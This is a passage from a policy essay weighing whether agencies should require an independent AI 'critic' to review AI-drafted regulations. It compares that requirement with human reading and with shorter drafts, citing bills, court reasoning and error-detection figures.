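- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025) is a bill that would make federal officials label AI-generated content. It exempts any "routine textual draft" that staff review before publication, so an agency could avoid the label by having someone glance at the text. The bill was still at the "introduced" stage in February, according to Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI bills.
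- Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, sets out the position of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in writing regulations. If agencies use it anyway, the group wants them to disclose when, how and which AI they used, test the systems before use, and have people verify the results. Its list of safeguards doesn't include a second model.
- Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. It would invalidate any law made that way, but Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that this had happened, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026).

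US law may already require some independent human review of public comments. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, cites a federal appeals court's view that an agency may break the law if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries of the comments. The post argues that an agency would run the same risk if it had a model answer the comments and then approved the answers without independent human effort. A second model could help staff find a skewed summary, but if this argument is right, it couldn't replace their own reading.

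### The case against any requirement

An independence requirement could make officials less careful. An official with a certificate of "independent AI review" may sign a draft without closely reading the important parts, which they would probably do if they knew nobody had checked it. The certificate also doesn't show how uneven the review was. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 79.5% of the numerical errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers but only 18.2% of the citation errors. If a regulation cites the wrong section of a statute, an official who trusts that critic could be more likely to miss the error than one who has no critic.

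The review may also become a formality, as human review often has. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes how people discovered a bad transcript by finding another source, comparing the two, and contacting the transcriber whose details appeared on the documents, after rereading hadn't helped. A rule that requires a second model to read the draft may mostly produce rereading, with very little of this kind of checking.

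Agencies tend to add steps to a process that isn't working, which doesn't necessarily help. Farrag tested a Google review tool in which AI reviewers go through a design in five stages. The tool took about nine minutes per document, compared with about two for a single reviewer, and found slightly fewer of the planted defects (45% versus 50%).

The strongest objection is that staff could use the time better. Sorting the critic's findings on the 200-page regulation takes them about 11 hours, which is enough to read the 40 riskiest pages at more than 16 minutes a page. By reading, they would understand the regulation better, and they might notice that a rule is unworkable, a flaw that is harder to plant in a test than a wrong date.

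Shorter documents would help even more. If the regulation has 50 errors spread evenly over 200 pages, cutting it to 100 pages removes about 25 of them. To match that, a critic would have to find half the errors and staff would have to correct every one it found. Cutting pages also produces no false findings, and it gives the official nearly ten minutes a page instead of five. Some of the length is unavoidable, because an agency has to answer significant public comments, but nobody has a reason to cut the rest when a model can write 200 pages as easily as 100. A mandatory critic might even encourage longer drafts by making them seem safe to sign.

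These objections are very strong against requiring a critic from a different vendor for every document, which would cost money everywhere and guarantee little. They are weaker against requiring a tested critic for binding regulations. The test shows which kinds of error the critic misses, so if it misses citation errors, for example, the official can be told to have someone check the citations by hand. An agency that uses a critic can also still shorten its drafts.

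An agency can test whether human readers would be a better use of the money. It could give one group of staff 11 hours to sort a critic's findings on a draft with planted errors, and another group 11 hours to read the same draft without a critic. If the readers catch more of the serious errors, the agency should spend the money on readers.
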